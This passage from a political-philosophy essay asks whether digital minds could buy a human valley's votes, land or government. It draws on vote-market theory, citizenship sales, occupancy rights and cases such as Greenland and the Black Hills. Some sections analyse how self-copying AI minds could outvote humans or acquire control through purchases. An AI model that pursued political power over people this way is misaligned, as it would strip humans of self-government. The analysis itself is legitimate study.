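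### The price of a majority

The digital community's offer of $10 million a vote was generous, and a buyer could get control of the valley for far less. Suppose a buyer offers $200 a vote and would use its control to raise taxes until each resident had lost $1 million. A resident thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her vote will decide whether the buyer gets a majority. Her expected loss from selling is $1 million divided by 10,000, or $100, so she accepts the $200.

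The buyer pays $1,000,200 for the 5,001 votes it needs, and the residents lose $10 billion. Each seller is $999,800 worse off than if the buyer had never come, and each resident who refused is $1 million worse off. Yet no seller made a mistake. If enough of her neighbours were going to sell anyway, she would have lost the $1 million whatever she did, and selling at least got her $200.

The low price depends on the assumed 1 in 10,000 chance. A resident who thinks each of her neighbours has an even chance of selling should put it nearer 1 in 125, which makes her expected loss about $8,000. A majority would then cost about $40 million, less than half of one percent of what the residents lose. Publishing a running count of sales wouldn't help much. After 5,000 cheap sales the buyer needs only one more vote, and it can offer any remaining resident slightly more than $1 million, bringing its total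 spending to about $2 million.

A buyer can do even better by offering extra for decisive votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider who can make such an offer can control a group's decisions at almost no cost. In an earlier draft, Dal Bó gives the example of a developer who wants three neighbours to sell her their shared green for a very low price. All three would lose by the sale, and she needs two votes. She promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for his loss if his vote is decisive.

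Each neighbour should then vote yes, whatever he expects the others to do. If the other two vote the same way, his vote changes nothing, and voting yes earns him a penny. If they split, his vote decides the matter, but the developer compensates him for his loss. So all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the green for three pennies.

In the valley, the same offer to all 10,000 residents would cost $100. The residents would have to believe that the buyer could pay about $5 billion if exactly 5,001 of them voted yes, since each of those votes would be decisive. They probably would believe it, because the digital community was prepared to spend $300 billion.

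In Dal Bó's model, if the buyer can't pay extra for decisive votes, it must fully compensate a bare majority to be certain of winning. That would also cost about $5 billion, still only half of what the residents lose, and 4,999 of them would get nothing.

Secret ballots give real elections some protection against these schemes, because a buyer can't check how anyone voted. That protection disappears in a permanent sale, where the buyer casts the vote. Conscience can also make vote buying more expensive. If each resident of the valley needed $5,000 to overcome her dislike of voting against her neighbours, the developer's scheme would cost $50 million instead of $100. So the taboo on vote selling is useful even if Brennan and Jaworski are right that it is only a convention.

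Dal Bó also shows that voters can defend themselves by making contracts with one another, for example by agreeing that anyone who votes for the project must pay the rest. A legal ban on vote sales protects them in much the same way. Each resident gives up the chance of $200 and avoids losing $1 million. She can support the ban without thinking that her neighbours are foolish or that she needs protection from herself.

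### The case for a market in votes

Sandel and Satz both wrote that nobody defends the outright sale of votes. Freiman defends it in *Vote Markets* (2014). He argues that a sale benefits both buyer and seller, and that citizens are already allowed to use their votes very badly, for instance by voting for an openly racist candidate. He compares vote selling with practices the law usually tolerates, such as legislators trading votes on each other's bills. He also argues that a market would let elections reflect how much people care about the result. If 50.01% of voters slightly prefer one candidate and the other 49.99% would emigrate if she won, it may be better for her to lose.

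Freiman considers an objection to vote buying from the economist Greg Mankiw. A public project would cost three voters $3 each in tax. Andy values it at $8, while Ben and Carl don't value it at all, so it would normally fail by two votes to one. But Andy pays Ben $4 for his vote. Andy and Ben each come out $1 ahead and Carl loses $3, so the three together are $1 worse off. Sandel replied that Carl would have lost just as much if Andy had persuaded Ben instead, and nobody would ban persuasion. Freiman agrees, and adds that voting can also impose losses on other people when no votes are sold.

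His answer to the worry about many sales is similar. A few uninformed votes do no harm and a great many could be disastrous, but hardly anyone wants to ban uninformed voting. This comparison is weak for a buyout, because the votes that residents sold would all go permanently to one buyer. Uninformed votes often go to different candidates, and the people who cast them can learn something before the next election.

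Freiman's evidence on prices also fits the collective problem. To show that poor people would not face irresistible offers, he cites an illegal trade in votes in Dodge County, Georgia, where two candidates for county commissioner paid between $20 and $40 a vote. About 11,000 people voted, close to the number in the valley, and the margin was 31 votes. At such low prices, an offer is less likely to overwhelm a poor seller, but someone might also be able to buy control of a government for little money.

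He suggests that the state could cap the price of a vote or the amount anyone spends on them. A price cap would help a buyer who wanted control by keeping votes cheap. A spending cap would have to be below about $1 million to stop the buyer who offers $200, and below $100 to stop one who copies the developer. Limiting how many votes each buyer may hold looks better, unless buyers can copy themselves. If 1.2 million digital minds could each buy one vote, they could still buy all 10,000.

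In *Against Vote Markets*, Archer and Wilson (2014) reply that Freiman has not answered the objection that vote markets would give the rich more power. James Stacey Taylor has also defended vote markets against this objection. *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (2017) uses Taylor's proposal as a test case and concludes that a vote market can't both prevent rule by the rich and deliver the benefits its defenders promise. This conclusion seems right about Freiman's argument from intensity. A market registers strong preferences only by letting people who care more buy more votes, and a limit on purchases strict enough to stop the digital community would also stop a poor resident with a desperate interest in one election.

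The digital minds may well have the strongest preferences in the valley, especially if a vote could cut off their power, but the poorest of them couldn't buy a single vote.

Freiman's comparison with political promises also has limits. A candidate who promises farm subsidies is trying to win votes with material rewards. Brooks, in *Vote Buying and Tax-Cut Promises*, accepts that campaign promises are a form of vote buying, and says that they are no less wrong than the illegal kind but, unlike it, are unenforceable. That difference matters a great deal for the residents, because a resident who has sold her vote can no longer vote against the candidate or vote her out for breaking a promise, as a farmer who likes the promised subsidy still can.

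### The voter who did not sell

John Stuart Mill held that a vote is a trust, which the voter must use for the public good and not for her private advantage. On this view she may not sell it, just as a judge may not sell a verdict. Freiman replies that this may be a good moral rule but would make a bad law, since a state that enforced it would have to stop selfish or thoughtless people from voting. That doesn't follow, because the law can let people use a power badly and still forbid them to sell it. A company director, for example, may make selfish or foolish decisions for years without losing her seat on the board, but she can't sell the seat.

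Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, offers an objection that doesn't depend on any duty to serve the public. He imagines three people, Seller, Upright and Buyer, on a long camping trip. They agree to decide by majority vote whether to make fishing rods or bows and arrows. Seller and Upright both want fishing rods, but Buyer pays Seller a small sum to vote for bows, and bows win two to one.

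Upright seems entitled to complain, even if Seller is the richest of the three and understood what he was doing. The campers were supposed to decide which tools to make. Seller still thinks fishing rods are better, but he voted for bows because he was paid to. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, people who disagree about a shared decision should treat one another's views on it as having equal authority. Upright accepted the vote on those terms, but the other two used it to make a private deal.

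This explains why persuading Ben is different from paying him, although Carl loses $3 either way. If Andy persuades Ben that the project is worthwhile, Ben's vote reflects his opinion of the project, and Carl can try to change that opinion. If Andy pays Ben, Carl's arguments can't change Ben's vote, because Ben already agrees with them.

The objection also covers some unpaid votes. If Seller had voted for bows as a favour to Buyer, Upright would have lost in much the same way. A permanent transfer is worse, because Buyer would have two votes on every later question and Upright would have one. In Agmon's terms, the objection is to alienation as well as to commodification.

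Opposing a market in votes need not mean condemning the mother who sells hers to pay for her daughter's treatment. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that poor people who sell their votes may do nothing wrong, and that legalising the market could still be wrong. The valley could therefore refuse to enforce her contract without punishing her for signing it, and it could pay for the treatment.

### If everyone agreed to sell

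The complaint Lippert-Rasmussen raises is Upright's, so it is much weaker if nobody is in Upright's position. Suppose the digital community again offers $10 million a vote, but now no sale takes effect unless all 10,000 residents sign. The residents have good advice, have waited a year, and are not short of money.

The condition also solves the collective problem. Dal Bó's cheap scheme works under any majority rule but fails under unanimity, because every vote is then decisive. A resident who would lose $1 million under digital government can prevent it by refusing to sign, so she has no reason to accept $200. If the loss really is $1 million each, the $10 million offer leaves every resident $9 million ahead. But unanimity gives each resident a veto, so one stubborn or greedy person could cost the other 9,999 almost $90 billion.

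If all the adults did sign, they would have little to complain about. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good life will say they chose badly, but they knew what they were giving up. The main objection concerns people who couldn't sign.

English trust law has a similar rule. The beneficiaries of a trust can end it early if they are all competent adults and all agree, but the adults can't end it on their own while other beneficiaries are children or not yet born. If a vote is partly a trust, the valley's children are among its beneficiaries.

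The effect on the valley's children depends on how long a sold vote lasts. If it lapses when the seller dies, the buyer's power gradually declines. With 100 sellers dying and 100 young people coming of age each year, new voters would match the sold votes after fifty years and outnumber them a year later. But the digital community could change the voting rules before then. If the sale covers all present and future votes in the valley, children will grow up under a government they can't remove because of a contract their parents signed.

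Parents make other political decisions for their children. A couple who emigrate may leave their children without a vote in the old country, but the children can usually become citizens of the new one. The valley's children would stay where they were and have no vote anywhere. They might not inherit $10 million, and inheriting it wouldn't give them a vote.

The sale will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born after it would never have existed without it. Its defenders could argue that it therefore can't have made those people worse off. But those people would be complaining about how the government treats them now. A woman of thirty can ask for a vote without asking anyone to undo the events that led to her birth.

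The residents could get most of what they want from the deal without selling anything. They could elect the digital community to run the valley for four years, on terms that included generous payments to everyone, and re-elect it if it governed well. They or their children could also choose someone else if it governed badly, a power that a permanent sale would remove.

### Buying a way in

The digital minds might prefer to buy citizenship from the valley's government instead of buying votes from its residents. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a scheme of this kind in *European Commission v Malta* (2025). Malta offered its nationality to foreigners who invested at least €1,310,000. Coudron's *Not yours to sell* breaks this down into €600,000 for the government, €10,000 for a Maltese charity or similar organisation, and a home costing at least €700,000, though an applicant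 could rent one instead. A Maltese citizen is automatically a citizen of the European Union, with the right to live in the other member states.

On 29 April 2025 the court ruled that the scheme broke EU law. According to its press release, *Union citizenship* (2025), each country decides who its citizens are but must respect EU law in doing so. The court described nationality as a bond of solidarity and good faith, with rights and duties on both sides. It held that granting nationality in direct exchange for a fixed payment turns it into "a mere commercial transaction" and can't create that bond. It also found that the scheme damaged the trust between member states, which have to recognise one another's citizens.

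The first of these reasons resembles the corruption objection. A familiar reply is that someone who has paid €1.3 million may become a devoted citizen, while people who are citizens by birth don't have to show any solidarity. The argument about trust is stronger because the sales burdened other countries. Malta received the money, and 26 other countries had to admit the people who paid it. In a campaign group's press release, *EU Court of Justice puts an end to harmful citizenship-by-investment schemes*, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2025) complains more specifically that corrupt people were buying their way into the EU.

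The legal question was closer than the ruling may suggest. The Investment Migration Council (2025), an industry body with an interest in the outcome, stresses that the court's Advocate General had recommended dismissing the case because the EU had no authority over the matter. The Government of Malta (2025) said on the day of the ruling that it respected the decision and would change its rules to comply.

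Under Malta's scheme, existing citizens kept their votes, though each newcomer made those votes count for slightly less. In the valley, each vote that the digital community buys adds to its power and leaves a resident without one. If the digital minds lived and worked in the valley, they would have the kind of ties that a payment can't supply, so the court's reasoning would not count against admitting them. It would only rule out selling them admission at a fixed price.

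### Being paid to leave

Governments also pay immigrants to leave. In September 2024 Sweden announced that from 2026 it would offer some immigrants up to 350,000 kronor, then about $34,000, to move back to their countries of origin. In *Paying Refugees to Leave* (2017), the political theorist Mollie Gerver argues that a state may pay refugees to return even to a dangerous country if they choose freely and the state will take them back in an emergency.

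Objections to selling entry mostly concern the buyer and the people he joins. He may have no connection to the country, and he gets ahead of applicants who need a home more. When people are paid to leave, the objection is that they may accept because they are poor or because the authorities have made their lives miserable. The offer can also hurt people who refuse it. If a government pays only one minority to leave, those who stay will know that it would prefer them gone, and their neighbours may ask why they didn't take the money.

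Gerver's second condition would greatly change the valley's deal. A resident who takes $10 million to leave, but may come back if her new home becomes unsafe, has not been bought out, because she keeps the part of her claim she would need most. Allowing her to return would burden the digital community very little if the valley kept a few homes and some energy in reserve.

Citizenship isn't fully inalienable. Many countries let an adult renounce it, although a 1961 United Nations convention requires its members to refuse if the person would be left with no nationality. But she can't transfer it to someone else. This suggests that a valley resident with another citizenship could be allowed to take money to give up her place there, provided that her vote disappears when she leaves. Nobody would gain a second vote, and she would still have a vote somewhere. A resident who sold her vote and stayed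 would be worse off in this respect, because she would still live under the valley's laws without a vote on them.

If nearly everyone left on these terms, the few who stayed would still lose the community they had governed with. The buyers might move into the empty houses, and could then ask for citizenship as residents without having bought any votes.

### Outnumbered without a sale

Once digital minds are citizens, the original residents can lose control without selling anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a rule of one vote per AI instance would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. If the valley gave votes to 100 digital minds and their number doubled every month, they could outvote all 10,000 humans after seven months. Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a majority to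 control taxes, welfare payments and property law.

Digital minds that held back from copying themselves would also lose. If one digital faction of 1,000 doubled every two months and another of ten doubled every month, the smaller faction would overtake the larger in the fourteenth month. Every faction would therefore have a reason to copy itself as quickly as it could, even if all of them would rather use the energy for something else.

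Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could make unlimited duplicates of themselves, we would expect constitutional changes to prevent elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change is to require anyone who makes copies to share her vote with them. If the 100 digital minds had one vote each and made copies until there were 1.2 million minds, they would still have 100 votes between them, or about 1% of the total, and each mind would have 1/12,000 of a vote.

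Making a mind and its copy share one vote seems fair on the day after the copying, when they agree about everything and one made the other partly to win an election. It seems much less fair twenty years later, when the two have different jobs, friends and opinions. The copy didn't choose to be a copy. Human parents also choose to have children, and we don't make them divide one vote among the family.

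The valley could give each copy a full vote after eighteen years, the same wait that most human citizens have. It would have to count calendar years, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would live through eighteen subjective years in less than a week. Copies made in large numbers today would still all get the vote together eighteen years later, so the valley would also have to limit how many copies anyone could make.

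Vote sharing also works only if the maker has a vote to share. A company has none, so the digital minds it made would get no share of a vote, however long they lived in the valley. And a maker could avoid a rule about duplicates by producing minds that differed slightly but all supported the same party.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the law might give copies that someone has made illegally in large numbers less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to remove the incentive to make them. They regard this as compatible with equal moral status. It is still hard on the copies, who would lose power because of someone else's crime. A fairer version would fully protect their lives and welfare immediately and delay only their votes, while the maker lost whatever it had hoped to gain.

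Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the humans' position. Each of these minds could have a full vote, and the humans would be safe though heavily outnumbered. But somebody would have filled the electorate with minds made to vote in a particular way, which the other rules are meant to prevent. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer new minds' preferences so that they will consent. Much would depend on whether those minds could later change their views, in which case the humans would have to persuade them like any other voters. If they couldn't, their maker would in effect have cast their votes.

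## Territory: land, residence and the right to govern

A digital community could try to buy the valley instead of winning its elections. The community's third offer, $10 million for each resident's land and share of the government, combines three things a buyer might want separately: land, the residents' departure, and jurisdiction.

The objections to buying out territory mostly concern paying residents to leave and selling the right to govern, rather than selling land. When a resident sells a field, the country's territory stays the same, and the new owner pays the same taxes and obeys the same laws as she did. A resident who takes money to leave for good may keep her field and rent it out, but she gives up living there. A government can also sell jurisdiction while residents stay on their own land, as when Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million.

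A buyer with enough plots can end up governing. Jurkevics (2021), in *Land Grabbing and the Perplexities of Territorial Sovereignty*, describes a rush for land, mostly in poorer countries. Deals that investors announced or completed in 2008 and 2009 covered about 56 million hectares, an area larger than France, compared with an average of 4 million hectares in earlier years. Formally, the investors bought only property, but Jurkevics argues that such a purchase also transfers some of the power to rule if it meets any one of four conditions: the contract overrides the country's laws or stops the government from regulating the buyer; the people who live on the land had no part in the deal; the buyer has sole control of water, roads or other things of public concern; or the buyer polices the land with its own force.

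A contract for a sugar project in Mali, for example, overrides any law passed after it was signed. Other contracts require the government to compensate the investor for laws that cost the investor money, which a poor government can't afford. The digital community could therefore drop jurisdiction from its offer and still get much of the same power. If it bought every field under a contract like these, the residents could still vote but could hardly afford to change anything.

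Jurkevics's second condition seems too broad. A landlord who sells a block of flats without consulting the tenants meets it, and few people would say that the new landlord governs them. The condition is more convincing when one purchase covers people's homes, workplaces and water supply.

### Why a place matters to the people in it

Stilz (2024), in *Climate Displacement and Territorial Justice*, argues that people have a right to remain in a place because they build their lives around it. They choose jobs, join congregations and make friends partly because they expect to stay nearby, and some pursuits, such as dog-sled racing, need a particular climate. She calls this an occupancy right and gives it three parts. A person may live permanently in a place and use it, so long as she doesn't wrong others. Other people may not move her, prevent her return or interfere in ways that undermine what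 she does there. They must also maintain the conditions that let her make stable plans, unless doing so would be unreasonably burdensome.

A tenant can have this right as fully as a landowner. In an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, Stilz calls it a kind of use-right, which gives a weaker claim to exclude others than full ownership does. So the valley's residents could cite it against anyone who tried to remove them, but it would be a poor reason to deny digital minds energy that nobody in the valley was using.

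Stilz thinks the loss of a life built around a place is hard to compensate. This counts heavily against forcing a resident out, but less against letting her leave, since she may want a different life. Stilz bases the right of occupancy partly on people's interest in controlling and revising their own plans, and a right that kept a resident in place against her will would defeat that interest. The same interest makes a promise never to return more doubtful than a decision to leave, because she may want to revise her plans again.

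Matthew Lister thinks people who have a range of good lives open to them have no claim to any particular way of life. His example is the Yupik of Alaska, whose traditional life is becoming harder as ice and permafrost melt. Stilz replies that policymakers wrong the Yupik by allowing excessive emissions, because nobody's interest in inefficient cars and houses is as weighty as the Yupik's interest in the lives they have built. But she accepts that people have a very strong interest in the emissions they need to live decently. Digital minds that need power to keep running would have this stronger kind of interest.

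Digital minds might not need power from the valley specifically, though. *Occupancy rights* (2020) objects that Stilz's right would mainly benefit settlers and peoples whose movements are predictable. Digital minds could be an extreme case of what her theory leaves out. A mind that can move to another data centre overnight may have no plans that depend on the valley, and therefore no occupancy right there, however badly it needs energy. If power from elsewhere would serve it equally well, nobody has to leave the valley to provide it.

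Margaret Moore, in *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015), distinguishes an individual's right to live in a place from a people's right to occupy it. For Moore, a people is a group whose members want to govern themselves together, are able to do so and have a history of political cooperation. The claim to territory belongs to the group, so on her view a resident has no separate share of jurisdiction to sell, just as a violinist can resign from an orchestra but can't sell a share of its right to use the concert hall.

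Stilz also treats self-determination as a group right, though she values it for what it does for individuals. She voted for John Kerry in the 2004 American election but accepted George W. Bush's victory because she accepted the procedure that elected him. She could not have seen his government in the same way if a foreign army had installed him. The residents could therefore turn down a digital government even if it would run their courts and hospital much better than they do. Stilz argues that if governing well were enough to create a right to rule, it would be hard to explain why a well-run state may not extend its borders.

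### Who could agree to a sale

Each resident can agree to her own departure, but transferring jurisdiction needs a collective decision. For secession, Stilz suggests a referendum with a very clear proposal, high turnout, and either a supermajority or repeated majorities. If the valley required a two-thirds majority, 6,667 residents could place the other 3,333 under a government they had rejected. Stilz would usually prefer a federal arrangement when only a bare majority wants to secede and a substantial group wants to stay. The valley could, for instance, give the digital community authority over the power supply and keep authority over everything else.

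It also matters whose majority counts, because a national majority can approve the loss of places where its members don't live. Jurkevics, for example, reports broad support in Indonesia for palm oil production, except among Indigenous groups. If the valley belonged to a country of fifty million, the other citizens might happily sell it and share the proceeds, so the residents would need at least a veto.

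The unborn can't consent, and Stilz's occupancy right gives them little protection, because they have no plans yet that a sale could disrupt. Moore's view protects them more, since a people can outlast all its present members. But it would be absurd to conclude that no generation may change its government. In 1948 Newfoundlanders voted by 52.3% to join Canada. Their descendants are Canadian citizens who can vote, and few people would say that the voters of 1948 had sold them. The residents' descendants would need votes too, and because digital minds could outvote them, the residents would also have to secure them some protection that a majority couldn't remove.

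### A market in sovereignty

Some legal scholars would make territory easier to trade. In *A Market for Sovereign Control*, Blocher and Gulati (2017) point out that people in many regions believe they would be safer, happier and wealthier under a different government. Those who most need to emigrate or vote their government out often can't. Blocher and Gulati want international law to make border changes easier where they would improve people's lives, and their proposal relies on residents' consent.

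Governments have often sold territory, but less often with the consent of the people living there. In the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, the United States bought from France land that makes up almost a quarter of present US territory. Neither government asked the inhabitants, and France sold a claim to land that Indigenous nations mostly still controlled.

Coyle (2017), in *Friendly and Hostile Deals in the Market for Sovereign Control*, points out that the proposal covers both friendly deals, in which all the affected parties consent, and hostile deals, in which one of them objects, most likely the state that would lose the region. Hostile deals might do the most good, because a government that mistreats a province may also refuse to let it go, but they are also the most likely to start a war.

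Critics doubt that such trade would work like a market. Competition disciplines a seller only when there are several buyers, and a mistreated province may have one plausible buyer or none. A government might have less reason to treat a province well if it expected someone to pay for the province's release. Distant powers could also trade in oppressed people more easily. The consent requirement is meant to prevent that, but people who fear their own government may vote for almost any other.

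The valley's residents are not badly governed, so this argument gives them little reason to sell. It applies better to the digital minds. If 1.2 million of them were running in the valley under laws made by humans who ignored their interests, they would be the ones who were badly governed. Blocher and Gulati's reasoning would then support letting them govern the site where they run, and no resident would have to leave.

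### The Black Hills, Greenland and Gaza

In a treaty of 1868, the United States set aside the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, as part of a reservation for the Sioux. The treaty required three quarters of the adult Sioux men to sign any later transfer of the land. After gold was discovered there, Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980) that the government owed compensation. The award was about $105 million, made up of $17.1 million for the land's value in 1877 and 5% interest for each year since. The tribes declined the money, which has been earning interest in a government account. PBS reported a total of $1.3 billion in 2011, and later press reports have put it close to $2 billion.

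The tribes hold that the hills were never for sale and that taking the money would end their claim to the land. Some members have gone to court to get the money paid out. If 100,000 people shared $2 billion, each would receive $20,000, which could matter a lot on some of the poorest reservations in the country. On Moore's account, the claim to territory belongs to the people as a whole, which helps explain why the tribal governments can still refuse on everyone's behalf. The award was for lost property, but Stilz told Public Ethics Radio that the right at stake when people are removed from their land is in some ways distinct from a property right. A court can estimate what the hills would have sold for in 1877, but that figure leaves out the loss of a home and of self-government.

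In January 2026 Reuters reported that American officials had discussed paying Greenlanders between $10,000 and $100,000 each to persuade them to leave the Kingdom of Denmark and perhaps join the United States. Paying the higher amount to all of the island's roughly 57,000 people would cost about $5.7 billion. The governments of Greenland and Denmark said the island was not for sale. In a poll a year earlier, 85% of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States and 6% supported it. Later in January 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plans for the island. He then withdrew the threat, said he would not use force, and announced the framework of an agreement after meeting the head of NATO.

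The payments would have been for jurisdiction alone, because nobody in Greenland owns land privately and nobody would have had to move. Greenlanders own their houses but have only a right to use the ground beneath them. A 2009 law lets them choose independence in a referendum, with the Danish parliament's approval, so the transfer could have been made lawfully. But a payment that depended on the result would have resembled an offer to buy votes. It would also have differed from the family allowances that Newfoundlanders could expect if they joined Canada, to which supporters might compare it. Those allowances came with citizenship and continued for years, whereas a single payment could be spent long before people knew how the new government would treat them. The White House had also not ruled out military force when Reuters published its report, so it would have been hard to tell whether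 a vote to join was freely given.

At the end of August 2025, the Washington Post described a 38-page proposal circulating in the Trump administration for the United States to administer Gaza for at least ten years while it was rebuilt. Gaza's roughly two million people would all have moved at least temporarily, either to other countries or to restricted zones inside Gaza. Those who chose to go abroad would have received $5,000, help with rent for four years and food for one year. Landowners would have received digital tokens in exchange for the right to redevelop their property, which they could have used to start a life elsewhere or redeemed later for a new flat.

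The proposal called departures voluntary, but the circumstances made consent doubtful. The war had displaced nearly everyone in Gaza and destroyed much of the housing, and nine days earlier a UN-backed monitor had declared a famine in part of the territory, a finding Israel rejected. People who refused to go abroad would still have had to leave their homes for a restricted zone. The planners also estimated that each departure would save $23,000, which gave them a reason to encourage people to go. Still, some people in Gaza wanted to leave, and withdrawing the money would not have made staying safer. A firm right to return would have met part of the objection. Under the peace plan Trump announced a month later, nobody would be forced to leave, and people who left would be free to return.

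All three cases involve people with long histories of conflict or colonial rule, so they may not predict how the valley's residents would respond. But the Sioux refusal fits the experiments in which offering money for sacred land made some people angrier.

### The last resident

Suppose 9,999 residents of the valley sell their land and leave, and one woman refuses. She keeps her house, her field and her vote, and nobody disputes her title to any of them.

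Her son is the only pupil left at a school that once had 1,500. The water network costs $5 million a year to run, which came to $500 each for 10,000 residents but now falls on her alone. The bakery and the doctor's surgery have closed. The road to the nearest town runs through fields owned by the digital community, whose members don't need it. The community could easily afford to maintain all this for her, but her water supply would then depend on her neighbour's decision to provide it.

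If people lose their votes when they leave, the last resident is now the whole electorate. This happened in Monowi, Nebraska, where the 2010 census counted one resident, Elsie Eiler. As mayor, she granted the liquor licence for her own tavern, but she ruled nobody else. If 1.2 million digital minds moved into the valley without votes, the last resident would rule all of them, which would be much harder to defend than anything the buyers had done. If they had votes, she would have one of 1,200,001. Either way, she could no longer govern the valley with her former neighbours.

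Stilz's theory wouldn't entitle the last resident to a state of her own. In the interview, Stilz says that a handful of dissatisfied people can't opt out of a state, because courts, policing and planning don't work if each house has its own. Jurkevics's term "world-building" describes the last resident's loss more precisely. It refers to the shared decisions about roads, water and land use through which people shape the place where they live. Jurkevics also thinks democratic citizens need squares, roads and other public places to meet. The last resident can still write to the owner, but she has nobody to meet in the square, and the community may now own that too.

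It is less clear that anyone has wronged her. Villages often empty as young people move to cities, and an old man who stays behind has no claim against those who went. If the valley's residents had to stay for one woman's sake, her right to a settled life would give her control over theirs. Her valley differs from these villages because a single owner acquired everything the others left behind. In an ordinary shrinking village, the empty houses are cheap, and newcomers may buy them and reopen the school.

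Jurkevics observes that small landholdings can spread power among citizens, while very large ones concentrate it. That suggests limiting how much land any one buyer may hold. The neighbours could still sell to someone else. As with votes, copies acting together would have to count as one buyer.

The third part of Stilz's occupancy right would also give the last resident a claim to the conditions her life depends on, within reason. Running a whole school for one child is probably unreasonable, but taking the child to the nearest one isn't. Before the digital community completed its first purchase, while the residents still had the votes, the valley could require it to guarantee her a right of way and water at the old price. At a 5% return, a fund of $100 million, or 0.1% of the $100 billion the community offered for the land and government, would pay for the water network indefinitely. An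 independent trustee would have to hold the money, or she would still depend on the buyer's goodwill.

Heyward (2020) proposes adding a right against "nonspatial removal" to Stilz's theory. The term fits the last resident, who has lost most of her old life without moving, including neighbours whom no fund could replace.

A better offer might let the residents move together. Stilz argues that when climate change makes a place uninhabitable, its people should have the power to relocate as a community, through a fair process, with enough territory to keep governing themselves. The digital community could offer the residents another valley, with a school, a hospital and a government of their own, instead of 10,000 separate payments. Something like this is happening in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, where an iron mine has made the ground unstable and the mining company is paying to move much of the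 town a few kilometres away. In August 2025 the company moved the church in one piece. The woman who refused $10 million might still prefer her old house, but she could move with her neighbours without giving up her vote or her son's school.

### Separate jurisdictions

Lucius Caviola has suggested that humans and digital minds could each govern their own territory. In his most ambitious version, humans would control Earth and digital minds would control the rest of the accessible universe. Digital minds could visit, work and trade in human territory, with some restrictions, but couldn't vote or hold other political power there. Caviola calls the idea speculative. He compares it to the way the United States respects Canada's borders even though it could invade.

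Under this arrangement the valley's government isn't for sale, so nobody has to put a price on it. Digital minds would govern themselves without buying that right from anyone, and they could multiply in their own territory without outvoting the valley's residents.

The border would not protect the valley if digital minds could still buy up all its fields. The valley could follow the Åland Islands, a self-governing, Swedish-speaking part of Finland, where a person generally needs a kind of regional citizenship both to vote for the islands' parliament and to own land. Newcomers can usually apply for it after five years of residence. Landowners probably get lower prices under this rule because fewer people can buy, but the valley could reduce that loss by letting outsiders lease land for limited periods.

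Caviola's division also leaves the first digital minds with nowhere to live, because the rest of the universe has no data centres yet. On Stilz's theory, a state's right to its territory depends on everyone else having somewhere they can live under just institutions and govern themselves. If digital minds count as inhabitants of the earth in her sense, humans who kept the whole planet would owe them a site on it. A site with as much energy as the valley could sustain 1.2 million digital minds. If their number doubled every month, they would need a second site of that size within a month, so the agreement would have to specify whether their territory could grow.

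The arrangement would last only while the stronger side respected it. Caviola doubts that digital minds would always respect it if they cared a great deal about using resources efficiently, since they might come to see humans as we would see a small nation that wasted enormous wealth.

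## Whether compensation can justify a forced transfer when digital minds have more at stake

Suppose the digital community stops trying to persuade the woman who refused all its offers, and instead asks the country's government to take her energy, land and vote and pay her the $30 million that each of her neighbours accepted. Most writers on the limits of markets discuss people who are willing to sell, so they say little about forced transfers. She may not sell her vote, and nobody may take it from her against her will, but the government may often take her energy even if she isn't allowed to sell it.

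### From a ban on selling to a ban on taking

Consent usually makes a transfer easier to justify. Taking someone's sofa is theft unless the owner agreed to it. So if a transfer is wrong even when the owner agrees, it should be at least as wrong when the owner objects. Compensation can't make the forced transfer easier to justify than a voluntary sale, because the owner is paid in both cases.

This argument works only if the reason for banning the sale also applies to the taking. Many bans exist to protect the holder from a bad bargain, and that reason doesn't settle how her claim compares with somebody else's urgent need. In many countries, a patient may not resell her prescription medicine. But if a stranger on her train is dying of an allergic reaction and she has the only adrenaline injector, another passenger may surely take and use it over her objections, provided that the patient isn't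 in danger herself and gets a replacement.

The law already treats selling and taking as separate questions. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways of protecting an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it by paying an amount the state sets, even if the holder would have demanded more. Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids even a willing sale. A single entitlement can fall under all three. A man can sell his house when sober but not when drunk, and must give it up at an official price if the government takes it for public use.

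The best reason for stopping the resident from selling her claim to food and energy was that she might be destitute after the money ran out. The government would expose her to the same danger if it permanently took the whole guarantee, so this reason gives some protection to the minimum she needs. It doesn't protect her surplus, and so doesn't settle whether the government may use her spare power this winter to keep 120 existing minds running.

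The argument is much stronger for votes, because the ban on selling them mainly protects other people. Suppose the government took 5,001 votes and gave them to the digital community. The other 4,999 residents would lose control of the valley just as they would if 5,001 neighbours had sold their votes. Paying the people who lost their votes would do nothing for the rest. A forced transfer of jurisdiction has the same fault, since it is an annexation even if people are paid.

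The government could instead give digital minds the vote. With 1.2 million new voters, each resident's share of the vote would fall from one in 10,000 to one in 1.21 million. That may be a serious loss, but each resident would still have a vote. Men's votes lost about half their weight when women gained the vote, and compensating the men would have been absurd.

People may also sell some things that nobody may force them to sell. A surgeon sells her labour every day, but few people would let a government force her to work in a private clinic at her usual fee. Governments take land for railways partly because the owner of the last field on the route could otherwise demand most of what the line is worth. The resident has no such power over the energy supply, because her neighbours' energy can already sustain 1,199,880 digital minds and hers would add 120.

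Compensating someone also assumes that she had a right to what she lost. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved, as if the owners had lost something rightfully theirs. Using a lot of electricity is hardly comparable to owning a person, but the question of who was entitled to what also arises in the valley. If digital minds had a right to some of its energy from the start, the government would have no reason to pay residents for giving up that part, because it was never theirs.

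### Whether the payment is a price

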